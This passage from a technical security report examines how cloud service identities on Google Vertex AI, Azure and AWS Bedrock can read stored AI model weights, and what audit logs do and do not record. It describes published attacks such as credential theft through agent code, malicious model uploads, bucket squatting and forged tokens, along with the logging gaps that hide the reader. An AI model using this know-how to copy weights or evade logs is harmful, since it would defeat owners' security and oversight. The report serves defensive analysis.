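Shparaga and Hasson also examined Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. Someone with permission to update an existing AI agent could add code to it and obtain the Reasoning Engine service agent's credentials, even without any permission on the project's storage. Those credentials gave access to files in the project's buckets, users' chat sessions and the AI agents' stored memories.

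Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, found that an attacker could exploit the same problem through a newly deployed AI agent. By default, the AI agent ran with the permissions of the Reasoning Engine service agent, which could read all the Cloud Storage data in the customer's project. The attacker need not work for the customer, because developers share ready-made AI agents and a company might deploy a harmful one thinking it was useful.

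| Starting position | Service agent obtained | Access to the project's storage |
|---|---|---|
| May start custom training jobs | Custom Code | Read and write |
| May view groups of machines running Ray | Custom Code | Read and write |
| May update an AI agent | Reasoning Engine | Read |
| May deploy an AI agent | Reasoning Engine | Read |

Shparaga and Hasson call their findings confused-deputy attacks because a user gains new rights. The attacks also involve excess permissions and stolen credentials. An AI agent that converts currencies, like the one in their test, does not need to read model weights. Once the researchers had the service agent's credentials, they could also send requests directly, without going through the service that normally used those credentials.

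Unit 42 also used the Reasoning Engine credentials outside the customer's project, to read deployment files in the tenant project and download private software images belonging to Google. The token's scopes covered Gmail and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow them. However, the agent had no permissions on those services by default, so the researchers did not get access to anyone's mail.

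### Weights copied out of tenant projects

The other half of the ModeLeak study bears most directly on weights. Unit 42 deployed a harmful model in a test project and found that it ran under an account called custom-online-prediction in the tenant project. The account had read-only access, but it could read every other model deployed from the same customer project, including other teams' models. The researchers copied these models out.

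These included adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Google's console did not let customers export the tuned language models, but this restriction did not protect the copies in the tenant project. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for. If a bank has tuned a public model, as in the earlier example, anyone can obtain the base model, so only the adapter is secret. If the base model is closed, a thief would also need a way to run it with the stolen adapter.

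As Unit 42 points out, this attack does not require a dishonest employee. An attacker could publish a harmful model and wait for a company to download and deploy it. The person who deployed it would appear in the log for an action that was part of their job.

Google fixed the problems that Unit 42 reported in 2024, but the researchers reached other deployments again in 2026. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes an attack on Google's Python toolkit for Vertex AI. When a developer uploaded a model without choosing a bucket for temporary storage, the toolkit built a bucket name from the project's ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed but not who owned it. An attacker could create the bucket first, and the toolkit would upload the model to it.

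That alone could be enough to steal the weights. Larch's developer would have uploaded the model to the stranger's bucket, without anyone reading a bucket in Larch's project. Cloud Storage would log the upload in the stranger's project, because that project owned the bucket. The AWS Security Agent plugin had the same fault, and in both cases correctly checking who requested the work would not have helped.

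Unit 42 also replaced the uploaded model with one containing the researchers' own code. Vertex AI's main service agent read the replacement about 2.5 seconds after the upload, and the code ran when the victim deployed the model. The code again obtained the credentials of a custom-online-prediction account. In their test environment, the researchers used these credentials to read files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights.

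The researchers do not explain how this relates to the 2024 fixes, but it suggests that those fixes did not fully separate one deployment from another. An attacker with the stolen credentials could also read some of the tenant project's logs, which showed other active deployments. These logs record Google's work for a customer, and the customer ordinarily cannot see them.

The attack worked only if the default bucket did not yet exist in that region, and it affected versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the toolkit. Google made the bucket names unpredictable on 31 March 2026. On 15 April it released version 1.148.0, which also checks who owns the bucket.

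### Google's replies

Google treated some of these reports as flaws and others as consequences of its design. In 2024 it made fixes for both ModeLeak findings, but Unit 42 does not describe the fixes in detail. Google's documentation still contains the warning about permission to start custom jobs, so the fixes may not have removed the Custom Code agent's wide access.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. This answer is hard to accept in the Ray case. Documentation can warn administrators that permission to create jobs is powerful, but few would expect a Viewer role to give write access to storage.

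After the Double Agents report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also changed the process for deploying AI agents and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account. Google told Unit 42 that separate controls prevented the service agent from altering the software images that other customers use.

### What the customer's log would have contained

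ModeLeak, Double Agent and Double Agents all describe access from inside a project, but none examines the customer's audit entries for the reads. Shparaga and Hasson recommend Google's threat detection for Agent Engine but do not report whether it detected their tests. Unit 42 shows a log from its AI agent's deployment, but only because the log revealed the name of one of Google's private software repositories.

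Google's documentation gives a partial answer. If an attacker used the Custom Code agent to read part-01 from Larch's own bucket, Larch would have a log entry for the read, provided Data Access logs were on. The entry would name the agent, as an entry for ordinary training would. It might also contain an unusual network address if the attacker used the agent's credentials from a computer outside Google Cloud, but a read from a machine inside Vertex AI could look routine.

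To find the person responsible, Larch would look for the action that gave them access to the service agent. Starting a custom job always produces an Admin Activity entry. But Google Cloud's table of audited operations for Vertex AI does not include updating an AI agent in Agent Engine or viewing a Ray cluster. The table may be incomplete. If it is complete, Larch might have a log entry for the Reasoning Engine service agent reading the weights but none for the update that caused the read.

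For copies in a tenant project, Larch would have only the log entry for the harmful model's deployment, with the name of a colleague who may have done nothing wrong.

### Bring your own service account

Google's recommended remedy, which Unit 42 calls "bring your own service account", lets a customer choose which identity an AI agent runs as. Larch would create a service account, say currency-agent, and give it only the permissions that the AI agent needs. Someone who took over the AI agent would get currency-agent's permissions and could not read the weights.

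The change also adds a check, because a user needs the iam.serviceAccounts.actAs permission on a service account to attach it to a resource. This lets administrators control who may use a powerful account, much as AWS customers can limit which roles Alice may assign. In the ModeLeak test, by contrast, permission to start a job was enough to use the Custom Code agent.

The log improves too. Google Cloud's sample entry for the use of actAs shows both the user who attached the account and the account itself. Such entries go in the Admin Activity log, so Larch would have them by default. If Larch uses a separate account for each AI agent, an entry for a read will also show which AI agent was responsible. With the default service agent, the same name would appear for all of them.

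A log entry that lists currency-agent is not enough to establish that Vertex AI made the read, because someone might have attached the same account to a virtual machine. To be more certain, Larch would need to use each account for only one purpose and watch for new actAs entries.

Running a program under the customer's own account does not protect the weights if the program has to read them. An AI agent that tests new versions of Larch's model, for example, needs an account that can read the files, and anyone who can change the AI agent's code may be able to use that access. Unit 42 therefore advises customers to limit who can deploy models in projects that contain sensitive models, and to keep test projects separate from production.

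Larch could go further and keep the weights in a project where nobody uses Vertex AI. According to Google Cloud, a Vertex AI service agent needs an additional role to read a bucket in another project, so the automatic grant in its home project would not be enough. Larch could then grant the agent access to one bucket at a time and keep unused training runs out of its reach. Once Larch deployed a model, though, Vertex AI would still copy it to a tenant project, where Larch's bucket permissions do not apply.

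## Microsoft's first-party applications, managed identities and internal tokens

On Google Cloud, a service agent's address identifies the project it serves. Azure can be more precise, because a customer can give a separate identity to a single resource, such as one backup vault or one machine learning workspace. Microsoft also has its own applications in customers' directories, and its services use internal tokens to call one another. In 2023 and 2025, failures in how Microsoft handled tokens left a great many customers' data open to unauthorized access at once.

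Suppose Larch keeps a third copy of its weights in Azure Blob Storage, under a storage account named larchweights. A storage account holds a customer's containers (Azure's equivalent of buckets) and has its own firewall. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, holds the identities of Larch's staff, programs and Azure resources. Each customer has a separate directory in Entra ID, called a tenant, which is unrelated to Google's tenant projects.

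To read part-01 from larchweights, a service has to pass two checks. The firewall checks where the request comes from, and Azure's authorisation system checks whether the requester may read the file.

| Route | Example | Who controls it? | What can it read by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed identity | Data Factory, which copies data between systems | Larch chooses its permissions; Microsoft handles its credentials | Nothing, until Larch grants it access |
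| First-party application | Azure Machine Learning | Microsoft owns the application and its credentials | Varies by application |
| Trusted-services exception | Azure Backup | Larch turns it on; Microsoft chooses the services | Lets services past the firewall; most also need permission to read |

### Managed identities

A managed identity is an identity in Entra ID that a customer attaches to an Azure resource. Microsoft creates and replaces the identity's credentials, so nobody at Larch holds a password that could be lost. Like an AWS service role, a managed identity can do only what the customer permits.

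Larch would normally give the identity an Azure role. Microsoft's *Configure resource instance rules and trusted services* gives Storage Blob Data Contributor as an example, which allows a resource to read, write and delete files. If larchweights has a hierarchical namespace, meaning real folders, Larch can instead add the identity to the access list of one folder or file. According to Microsoft, the identity can then reach only that folder or file.

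Anyone who can change what the resource does can use its identity. Suppose Ben has no access to the weights but can edit Larch's Data Factory, whose managed identity can read them. He could add a step that copies part-01 to another location. Azure would check Data Factory's permission to read the file, not Ben's, much as AWS would check the permissions of a powerful role that Alice had assigned to a service.

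### First-party applications

A first-party application belongs to Microsoft. Its record in a customer's directory is called a "service principal". The term means something else on AWS, so it appears here only in connection with Microsoft's logs and directory records. Larch cannot see or replace the application's credentials.

These applications can appear in a directory without anyone at Larch adding them. For example, buying a Microsoft licence can make a tenant eligible for one. Microsoft has added fields to Entra's audit log that show how each service principal was created and which of the customer's subscriptions made the tenant eligible for it. But an application does not always have a service principal in the tenant, as Microsoft notes in its guide to recognising its own applications in sign-in reports. An administrator who searched the directory for Microsoft's applications could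 therefore miss some that appear in the logs.

### The trusted-services exception

If Larch limits larchweights to its office network, it may also block Azure services that connect from elsewhere. Microsoft therefore lets customers make an exception for services on a list it maintains, but this exception is not an identity.

Microsoft lets a group of 12 services perform selected operations if they are registered in the same tenant as the storage account. Azure Backup, for instance, can back up and restore certain virtual machine disks. The most notable service for model weights is Azure Import/Export, which can export data from Azure Storage on physical disks.

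A longer list, with about 50 entries, covers services that use managed identities, including Azure Machine Learning, Data Factory and AI Search. Once past the firewall, a resource from one of these services can read data only if its identity has permission. If a stranger points a Data Factory in another tenant at larchweights, Azure refuses the request because the factory's identity has no role there.

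The exception is still broad because it admits every instance of every service on the list, whereas a "resource instance rule" admits one named resource. That resource must be in the storage account's own tenant but can belong to any subscription in it. Microsoft recommends resource instance rules for access to specific resources, and they suit model weights better than the exception does because few services need to read weights.

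Turning off public network access does not cancel the exception. If Larch turned the exception on while the account accepted selected networks, it would stay in effect after Larch set public access to "Disabled". Microsoft says this is intentional, because trusted services take precedence over other network restrictions. An administrator who saw "Disabled" could wrongly conclude that only Larch's private network could reach the weights. Administrators can find the exceptions on the storage account's Networking page, or in the "Bypass" property if they use PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool.

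### What the storage log records

According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*, Azure keeps a log of reads only if the customer creates a diagnostic setting, which sends the log to a place the customer chooses. Customers select reads, writes and deletions separately, so Larch would need to include the StorageRead category. Microsoft lists an export charge for all three categories. How long the entries last depends on where Larch sends them.

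Microsoft's *Troubleshoot with storage resource logs* says that Azure logs anonymous requests once logging is on, which gives it broader coverage in this respect than Google's audit log. If Larch accidentally made the weights public, the log should therefore still contain the downloads. However, *Azure Storage*, a guide from Sumo Logic, a company that sells log analysis, explains that Azure does not log requests made by the Blob Storage service itself, such as those that create or delete logs. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers replication to another storage account.

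Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* includes a sample of the identity fields. Abridged, it reads:

```
"identity": {
  "type": "OAuth",
  "authorization": [{
    "roleAssignmentId": "00aa00aa-...",
    "result": "Granted"
  }],
  "requester": {
    "appId": "00001111-...",
    "objectId": "aaaaaaaa-...",
    "tenantId": "aaaabbbb-...",
    "uniqueName": "someone@example.com"
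  },
  "delegatedResource": {
    "resourceId": "a0a0a0a0-..."
  }
}
```

"OAuth" means that the requester presented a token. The appId field identifies the application, objectId identifies the identity that made the request, and tenantId identifies the directory that the identity belongs to. The roleAssignmentId shows which permission grant allowed the read, so Larch would know which one to remove.

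The delegatedResource field is meant to identify a resource, such as a particular virtual machine, that accesses storage on the owner's behalf. It could be used to answer the third question precisely, as inScopeOf could on AWS. Microsoft does not list which services fill it in.

Most of these details are missing when a program uses an account key, a password that gives access to everything in the storage account. The entry contains a hash of the key (a fixed-length code computed from it) and shows which of the account's two keys the program used, but it does not identify the requester. If a service and an engineer both used key1, Larch would have to distinguish their reads by network address and software name. Larch can prevent this by turning off key access.

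The log also contains the requester's network address, the size of the response and, for partial downloads, the range of bytes. Larch could use the sizes and ranges to work out whether a program had fetched a whole file, as it could with S3's server access log. When the requester is a service, the address shows at most where the data first went.

Even without the log, Azure automatically collects some totals, including Egress, which counts the bytes leaving the storage account each minute and can be broken down by type of request and authentication. If someone copied all 1.6 TB of a model the size of Kimi K3, the total would probably be conspicuous. However, Egress includes traffic that stays within Azure, and it does not show which file was read or who read it.

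### Sign-in logs

A storage log entry shows that an identity read a file. Entra's sign-in logs show when an identity obtained a token, much as an AssumeRole entry does on AWS. Microsoft records managed identities' sign-ins in a separate log from those of other applications, so an investigator who searched only the service principal sign-in log would not find Data Factory's managed identity.

That log also omits Microsoft's own applications when they obtain tokens for an internal job with no user involved. Microsoft says it leaves these entries out so that customers do not pay for records of its internal tokens. Customers may therefore see that a Microsoft application has used their directory but find no matching sign-in.

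Microsoft has since introduced a separate log for this activity, MicrosoftServicePrincipalSignInLogs, as a public preview. Microsoft described it as an optional addition for transparency, and customers have to create a diagnostic setting to receive it. The log covers requests for tokens, not reads of files, so even a complete set of entries would not show that a service had read part-01.

Microsoft calls the log "not necessary for security investigations" in its documentation for Azure in China. The same page lists some of the applications that appear in the log, including Azure Machine Learning and the Storage Resource Provider, which lets customers manage storage accounts and their keys. The list isn't fully reliable, because it gives Azure's sign-in service and a data-analysis product the same ID, and two other applications share another ID.

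Entra keeps its activity logs for 7 to 30 days, depending on the customer's licence, according to Microsoft in the same edition, compared with 90 days for CloudTrail's event history. If Ben changed the Data Factory in March and Larch discovered the theft in June, the sign-in entries from March would survive only if Larch had exported them.

### Scoring the three routes

The table assumes that Larch has turned on StorageRead and that the service used a token, not an account key.

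| Route | Is the read in the log? | Which service? | For which account or resource? | Who was the originator? | Where did the data go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed identity | Yes | Yes, by looking up the identity | The resource, if it does not share its identity with others | No | Only the first address |
| First-party application | Probably; no published sample | Yes, from appId | Only if delegatedResource contains it | Only if the application used a user's identity | Only the first address |
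| Trusted-services exception | Depends on the identity | Depends on the identity | Depends on the identity | Depends on the identity | Only the first address |

None of the documented fields shows whether a request needed the exception to get past the firewall. Larch could find out only by comparing the address in the entry with the firewall settings at the time.

Managed identities give the best answer to the third question. The fourth is the main gap, as it is with Google's service agents. If Ben's change to the Data Factory caused the read, the storage log entry would identify the Data Factory, and Larch would have to look for Ben in the Data Factory's change record. For access by its own support staff, Microsoft offers an approval process called Customer Lockbox.

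### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

All of these answers depend on the token being genuine. Microsoft's identity systems sign tokens with secret keys, and a service that receives a token checks the signature. Anyone who has a signing key can therefore issue tokens in other people's names.

A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this in May and June 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel that investigated major incidents, links the group to the Chinese government. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in 2021. The key should not have worked for business or government mail, but it did because of a flaw in how Microsoft's Exchange Online mail service checked tokens.

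The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log of access to individual mail items. On 16 June 2023 the alert went off several times, and the department contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft took ten more days to establish that someone was using its signing key.

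*Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, explains that the clue to the intrusion was an application ID in the log entries, because that application did not normally open mail at the affected agency. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. Microsoft supplied this log only to customers with its most expensive type of licence.

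The log alone was not enough, because the activity could have been normal and the alert had raised false alarms before. The State Department had spent three years learning which applications usually opened its mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, and that smaller ones would find this difficult.

Other victims had much less evidence. Microsoft turned on the detailed log for those it had identified, but it could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. It first told the Commerce Department that the group had taken data on 21 June, but records later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft had used internal logs that customers did not have, and it gave the department only part of the data.

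Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not check Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the victims did not have the log. It also spent two days collecting the victims' phones and other devices because Microsoft's first advice suggested that the group was stealing tokens from those devices.

Microsoft's own records also did not show how or when the group obtained the key, and Microsoft had still not found out by the end of the Board's review. The intrusion may have begun before 15 May, the date Microsoft published, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days.

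Microsoft believes that the group read only mail, but the Board found that the key could also have given it access to other Microsoft applications. If someone used a forged token to read larchweights, the storage service would presumably log the request as usual, recording the identity claimed in the token, which might belong to an innocent engineer. Larch's best clue could again be an appId that had never read the weights before, provided that StorageRead logging was already on and the thief had not imitated a familiar application.

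### Actor tokens and CVE-2025-55241

In July 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that would have left victims without even that clue. According to his *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the flaw involved "Actor tokens", an undocumented type of token that Microsoft's services use when they call one another on a user's behalf.

Actor tokens serve a similar purpose to AWS's forward access sessions, but their limits are much weaker. Exchange could use an Actor token to act as any user in the tenant, not just the one who had called it, when accessing the service it had requested the token for. The token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it in that time. It also bypassed Conditional Access, the rules customers use to restrict how and from where people sign in.

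This would have been dangerous even within one tenant, but Azure AD Graph, an older interface to the data in Entra ID, did not properly check which tenant a token came from. Mollema could use a token from his own test tenant to act as a user in another tenant, including a Global Administrator, who controls the whole tenant. On AWS, Larch can protect its bucket from a stranger's request by checking aws:SourceAccount. The check missing from Azure AD Graph belonged in Microsoft's software, and no customer setting could replace it.

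Mollema tried the steps only in tenants that he was allowed to use. The victim's logs would have contained the following:

| Step | Entry in the victim's logs |
|---|---|
| Obtain an Actor token | None |
| Use it to act as one of the victim's users | None |
| Read users' details, security policies and disk recovery keys through Azure AD Graph | None |
| Change the directory, for example by creating an administrator | Usually an audit entry, but a misleading one |

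The reads left no entry because Azure AD Graph normally gave customers no log of individual requests. Microsoft was testing one, but Mollema knew of no tenant that had it.

The entry for a change would contain the user name of the Larch administrator whom the attacker was impersonating, so to someone who checked only that field, the administrator would appear to have made the change. But the display name beside it would be that of a Microsoft application, such as "Office 365 Exchange Online". Mollema and two other researchers used this mismatch to write a search for signs of abuse. The search has to leave out changes to groups, because Exchange legitimately uses Actor tokens to create some groups.

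An attacker could have moved from the directory to reading stored weights, because Global Administrators can give themselves rights over a tenant's Azure subscriptions. Suppose the attacker created an account in Larch's directory, gave it permission to read larchweights, and downloaded part-01. If StorageRead was on, Larch's log would record the read under a real identity from Larch's directory. The entry would be accurate, but Larch would still have to discover that nobody on its staff had created the account, and the audit entry for the account's creation would attribute it to an innocent administrator.

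Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August, Microsoft stopped issuing Actor tokens for Azure AD Graph to anyone using credentials that a customer could add to an application. According to Mollema, this effectively reserved these tokens for Microsoft's internal services. Microsoft had announced in July that it was removing old practices of this kind, but did not disclose how many of its services still relied on them.

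Microsoft published the flaw on 4 September as CVE-2025-55241. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives it the maximum severity score of 10. SecurityWeek quotes Microsoft's notice that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". Customers did not need to act for the repair, but to find out whether anyone had already used the flaw, they would have had to search their own audit entries, which covered only changes.

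Mollema reports that Microsoft found no past abuse of the flaw in its "internal telemetry", the operating data it collects from its own services. He does not report how far back the data went or whether it covered every read through Azure AD Graph. AWS's statement about AppSync was more specific, because AWS had checked logs going back to the service's launch. Microsoft may well be right that nobody exploited the flaw, but customers cannot independently confirm it.

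### Changes in log access

Most of Storm-0558's victims had not bought the log that showed its activity. The reads that Mollema described would not have appeared in any log that customers could buy. Paying for better logs therefore helps only when the service that holds the data records each read and the provider shows customers those records.

Microsoft first changed the commercial terms for its security logs. In its March 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board noted that Microsoft had "until recently" sold detailed logs as part of a paid package, and it urged all providers to stop selling them this way. It recommended that providers log every access to customers' business data, including their own access, show customers the entries at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months.

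By that standard, Azure's current logs are incomplete. Azure does not log reads from Blob Storage until a customer creates a diagnostic setting, and exporting the entries costs money. Entra keeps its logs for 7 to 30 days, which is also well short of six months.

The Board had complained that customers could not tell which tokens came from the same original sign-in, which made the intruders hard to follow. Microsoft's sign-in logs now include a session ID to help link these records. They also identify which tenants own the application and the resource it used, so customers can more easily find access across organisations.

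Collecting the log of Microsoft's own applications is a further step, though Microsoft is wrong to dismiss its value for investigations. An unfamiliar application ID led to the discovery of Storm-0558, and the only sign of a change made with an Actor token was a Microsoft application's name in the wrong place. Larch should therefore want a record of which Microsoft applications normally obtain tokens in its tenant. The log probably would not have exposed Mollema's attack, however, because he found that Microsoft issued Actor tokens without logging them, and in his tests it issued them in the attacker's tenant, not the victim's.

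## Weights held in accounts that the cloud provider operates

In the cases so far, Larch usually owned the storage where services read its weights, so it could at least turn on a log. It loses that option if it sells access to its model through a cloud's model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). Customers of these services send prompts to models from many developers. The servers that answer the prompts need a copy of the weights, which the cloud provider often keeps in its own account.

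### Which models the clouds host and who runs them

On Bedrock, AWS runs each developer's models from a "model deployment account" for that developer. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the developers cannot access these accounts. *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024) places the original model in an S3 bucket in a separate AWS account, with another bucket for customers' fine-tuned versions. AWS has since replaced the software that runs the models, but its *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) still lists isolation in model deployment accounts as part of the design.

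The three clouds host many of the same closed models, under different arrangements:

| Model service | Models | Who runs the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra | AWS |
| Google's platform | Gemini | Google |
| Google's platform | Claude | Google, or Anthropic for a version sold through Google's bill |
| Google's platform | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, by invitation | Not clear from public announcements |
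| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Foundry | Claude | Anthropic, on Azure's machines or its own |

OpenAI's weights have spread to more hosts only recently. Microsoft was the only cloud provider that could offer OpenAI's models until the two companies revised their agreement in April, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) appeared on 8 September, and Moneypenny (2026) announced Microsoft's versions two weeks later in *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry*. Google has only a limited preview, open to approved customers for development and internal testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). This list will date quickly, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, as Riley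 (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*.

The last column of the table matters most for the log of reads. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, whereas Anthropic runs Claude there (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lets customers choose between Azure's machines and Anthropic's, and Anthropic operates the service on both. If Anthropic also owns the Azure storage account that holds the weights, it can turn on Azure's log of reads and see the entries. Anthropic does not appear to have published who owns that account. Microsoft would control the machines and the logging system either way.

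Claude is also available on the other two clouds in more than one way. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) reports on the version that Anthropic runs and Google bills for. AWS customers can choose between Bedrock and a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, according to AWS (2026). A customer who chooses between them may therefore be unknowingly deciding whose logs record the reads of Claude's weights.

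### Where the developer's log ends

Suppose Larch offers its model on Bedrock and a bank uses it. Larch has turned on data events for larch-weights, and the bank has an ordinary CloudTrail trail.

| Step | Larch's log | The bank's log | Who else could have a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch's program reads the files to send them to AWS | A read of each file | Nothing | AWS, of the delivery |
| AWS copies the files into the model deployment account | Nothing | Nothing | AWS |
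| A new server loads the weights | Nothing | Nothing | AWS |
| The bank sends a prompt | Nothing | A call to the model, if the bank logs such calls | AWS |

AWS does not seem to have published how developers deliver closed models. If an AWS service collected the files from larch-weights, the entries in the first row would name that service or a role instead of Larch's program. Either way, those are the last entries Larch receives.

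CloudTrail sends its entries for a read to the reader's account and the bucket owner's account. In the second and third rows, AWS owns both accounts and Larch cannot access either. No setting in Larch's own account changes this.

The bank cannot see reads of the weights either. Its log can show which of its employees or programs called the model and when. But a server loads the weights once and then answers many requests, so a call to the model is a different event from a read of the file. If someone copied the weights out of the deployment account, the bank's log would not show it.

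For the copy on Bedrock, then, Larch cannot get past the first of the five questions.

When a customer fine-tunes a model, Bedrock makes a separate copy of the original and trains that copy, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*. If the bank tunes Larch's model, the new copy contains Larch's work and whatever the model has learned from the bank's records. Its theft would harm both companies, but neither would receive a log entry when someone read the file.

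Larch may not see how customers use its model either. AWS keeps some prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS does not share them with the developers. This protects the bank's privacy, but Larch therefore knows very little about what happens in the account that holds its weights.

### Weights that a customer imports

Bedrock also runs models that customers bring themselves. The bank might have tuned an open model such as Llama in its own account, and want AWS to run it. In this case the bank's log covers the beginning of the process:

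1. The bank creates a service role that can read its bucket. The trust policy in AWS's *Create a service role for importing pre-trained models* names bedrock.amazonaws.com and tests both source keys, so Bedrock can take on the role only for an import job in the right account.
2. An employee starts the import job. CloudTrail records it, and detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered* lists what an investigator can find in the entry, including the employee's identity and access key, the network address and the location of the files in S3.
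3. Bedrock takes on the role and reads the files. If the bank has turned on data events, its log should contain these reads under the role's name.
4. Bedrock stores its own copy. From this point the model is "managed and stored by AWS", according to AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*.

The sample trust policy in the first step has a different placeholder account number in each condition. The bank has to replace both with its own account number, or AWS will refuse the role, because no job can belong to two accounts.

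The bank can use the entries from steps 2 and 3 to attribute these reads better than most service reads. It can match the reads to the job by time and role, which identifies the originator, and the job shows where the data went. The match is fairly reliable if the bank uses the role for nothing else.

The log does not help from step 4 onward, because a server that loads the imported model in June reads AWS's copy. By then the bank could have removed Bedrock from its bucket policy or deleted the original file without affecting that copy. By default, AWS encrypts the copy with keys that AWS owns and whose use the bank cannot audit. If the bank supplies its own key, AWS creates a grant that lets Bedrock use it, and the record of the key's use may give the bank some indirect evidence of reads.

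The files may also come from another company's bucket, for example if a consultancy tuned the model for the bank. AWS's *Cross-account access to Amazon S3 bucket for custom model import jobs* adds an aws:ResourceAccount condition, which names the account that must own the bucket. The AWS Security Agent plugin lacked this kind of ownership check. The consultancy, as the bucket's owner, can also log the first read.

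Customers may have even less of a record when they import Amazon's own Nova models, which they can tune in SageMaker and then move to Bedrock. For these models, the import role reads from an "Amazon-managed" bucket that SageMaker creates. If that bucket belongs to an account that AWS operates, the customer would not receive the bucket owner's log entry even for the first read, and would have only the record of the import job.

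Google's platform has the same division between a customer's own bucket and the tenant projects where Vertex AI keeps copies of deployed models.

### How AWS protects the hosted copy

*Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, an AWS post by the engineer who leads the work, gives the most detail on the machines that run Bedrock's models. Mantle, Bedrock's current engine, runs on machines with no remote login tools, so AWS's own staff cannot sign in to them. AWS installs only software with a valid signature. For the parts of Mantle that handle weights, a security chip also produces signed measurements of the machine's software, a procedure called attestation.

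These measures would stop some of the attacks described earlier. For instance, an employee with a stolen password would have nothing to log in to.

The promise about staff access refers to customer data, meaning prompts and answers. It should also protect weights in a Mantle machine's memory, since nobody can sign in to read them. But the weights are also stored as files, and the post does not explain which people or services can read those files. Attestation does not fill this gap, because it can show that a machine runs approved software but does not cover reads by other machines.

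AWS also states that it logs and audits any access to systems that hold customer data, and monitors that access for anomalies. Larch would want much the same for its weights, except that here AWS keeps the log. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, its chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, calls Mantle's protection for model weights "industry-leading" but gives no evidence for the comparison.

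According to a timeline in slides from AWS (2026), the security firm NCC reviewed AWS's claims about Nitro in 2023. Nitro is the underlying hardware and software that separate virtual machines from one another and from AWS's staff. The review cannot have covered attestation for ordinary virtual machines, which came two years later, or Mantle, which came after that.

### What a developer can get in place of a log

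Contracts between the developers and the cloud providers are not public, but documents for customers reveal a few of their terms. AWS's *Data retention* says that some developers require Amazon to have people review prompts as a condition of access to their models. Developers can evidently impose duties on AWS, and a large one could presumably insist on being told if its weights were stolen, but it is not known whether any has done so.

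| Possible substitute | What AWS has made public | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to report thefts | AWS handles incidents in the Bedrock service itself | Whether AWS must tell the developer, and how soon |
| Shared alerts | AWS monitors its own staff's access for anomalies | Whether a developer receives any of the alerts |
| Audits | Outside auditors examine Bedrock's controls | Whether developers can send their own auditors or see the log of reads |
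| Attestation | AWS measures the software that handles weights | Whether developers can check the measurements |

The first entry comes from AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, which is written for customers. It specifies who investigates a break-in to the service but does not mention developers or their weights.

Certifications are the easiest substitute to obtain because AWS already has them. AWS's SOC 1, 2 and 3 reports, in which auditors assess a company's controls, cover Bedrock, as do several ISO security standards and Level 2 of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR scheme. Larch could learn from such a report that AWS restricts access to its systems and reviews its logs, at least in the cases the auditors sampled, but not whether somebody read part-01 on 3 June.

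A developer with enough bargaining power could ask for something closer to a real log. For example, AWS could send Larch an entry, with customers' details removed, each time anything read Larch's files in the deployment account. AWS already sends the owners of S3 Tables a similar entry for compaction. No public document describes such a feed for hosted weights.

### Published commitments on partners' environments

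Anthropic has published more than most developers about the security of its weights. Its 2025 report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes the ASL-3 standard, which is meant to prevent misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4. The 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out the standard, required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the criteria even "in a third-party partner’s environment that may have a different set of safeguards".

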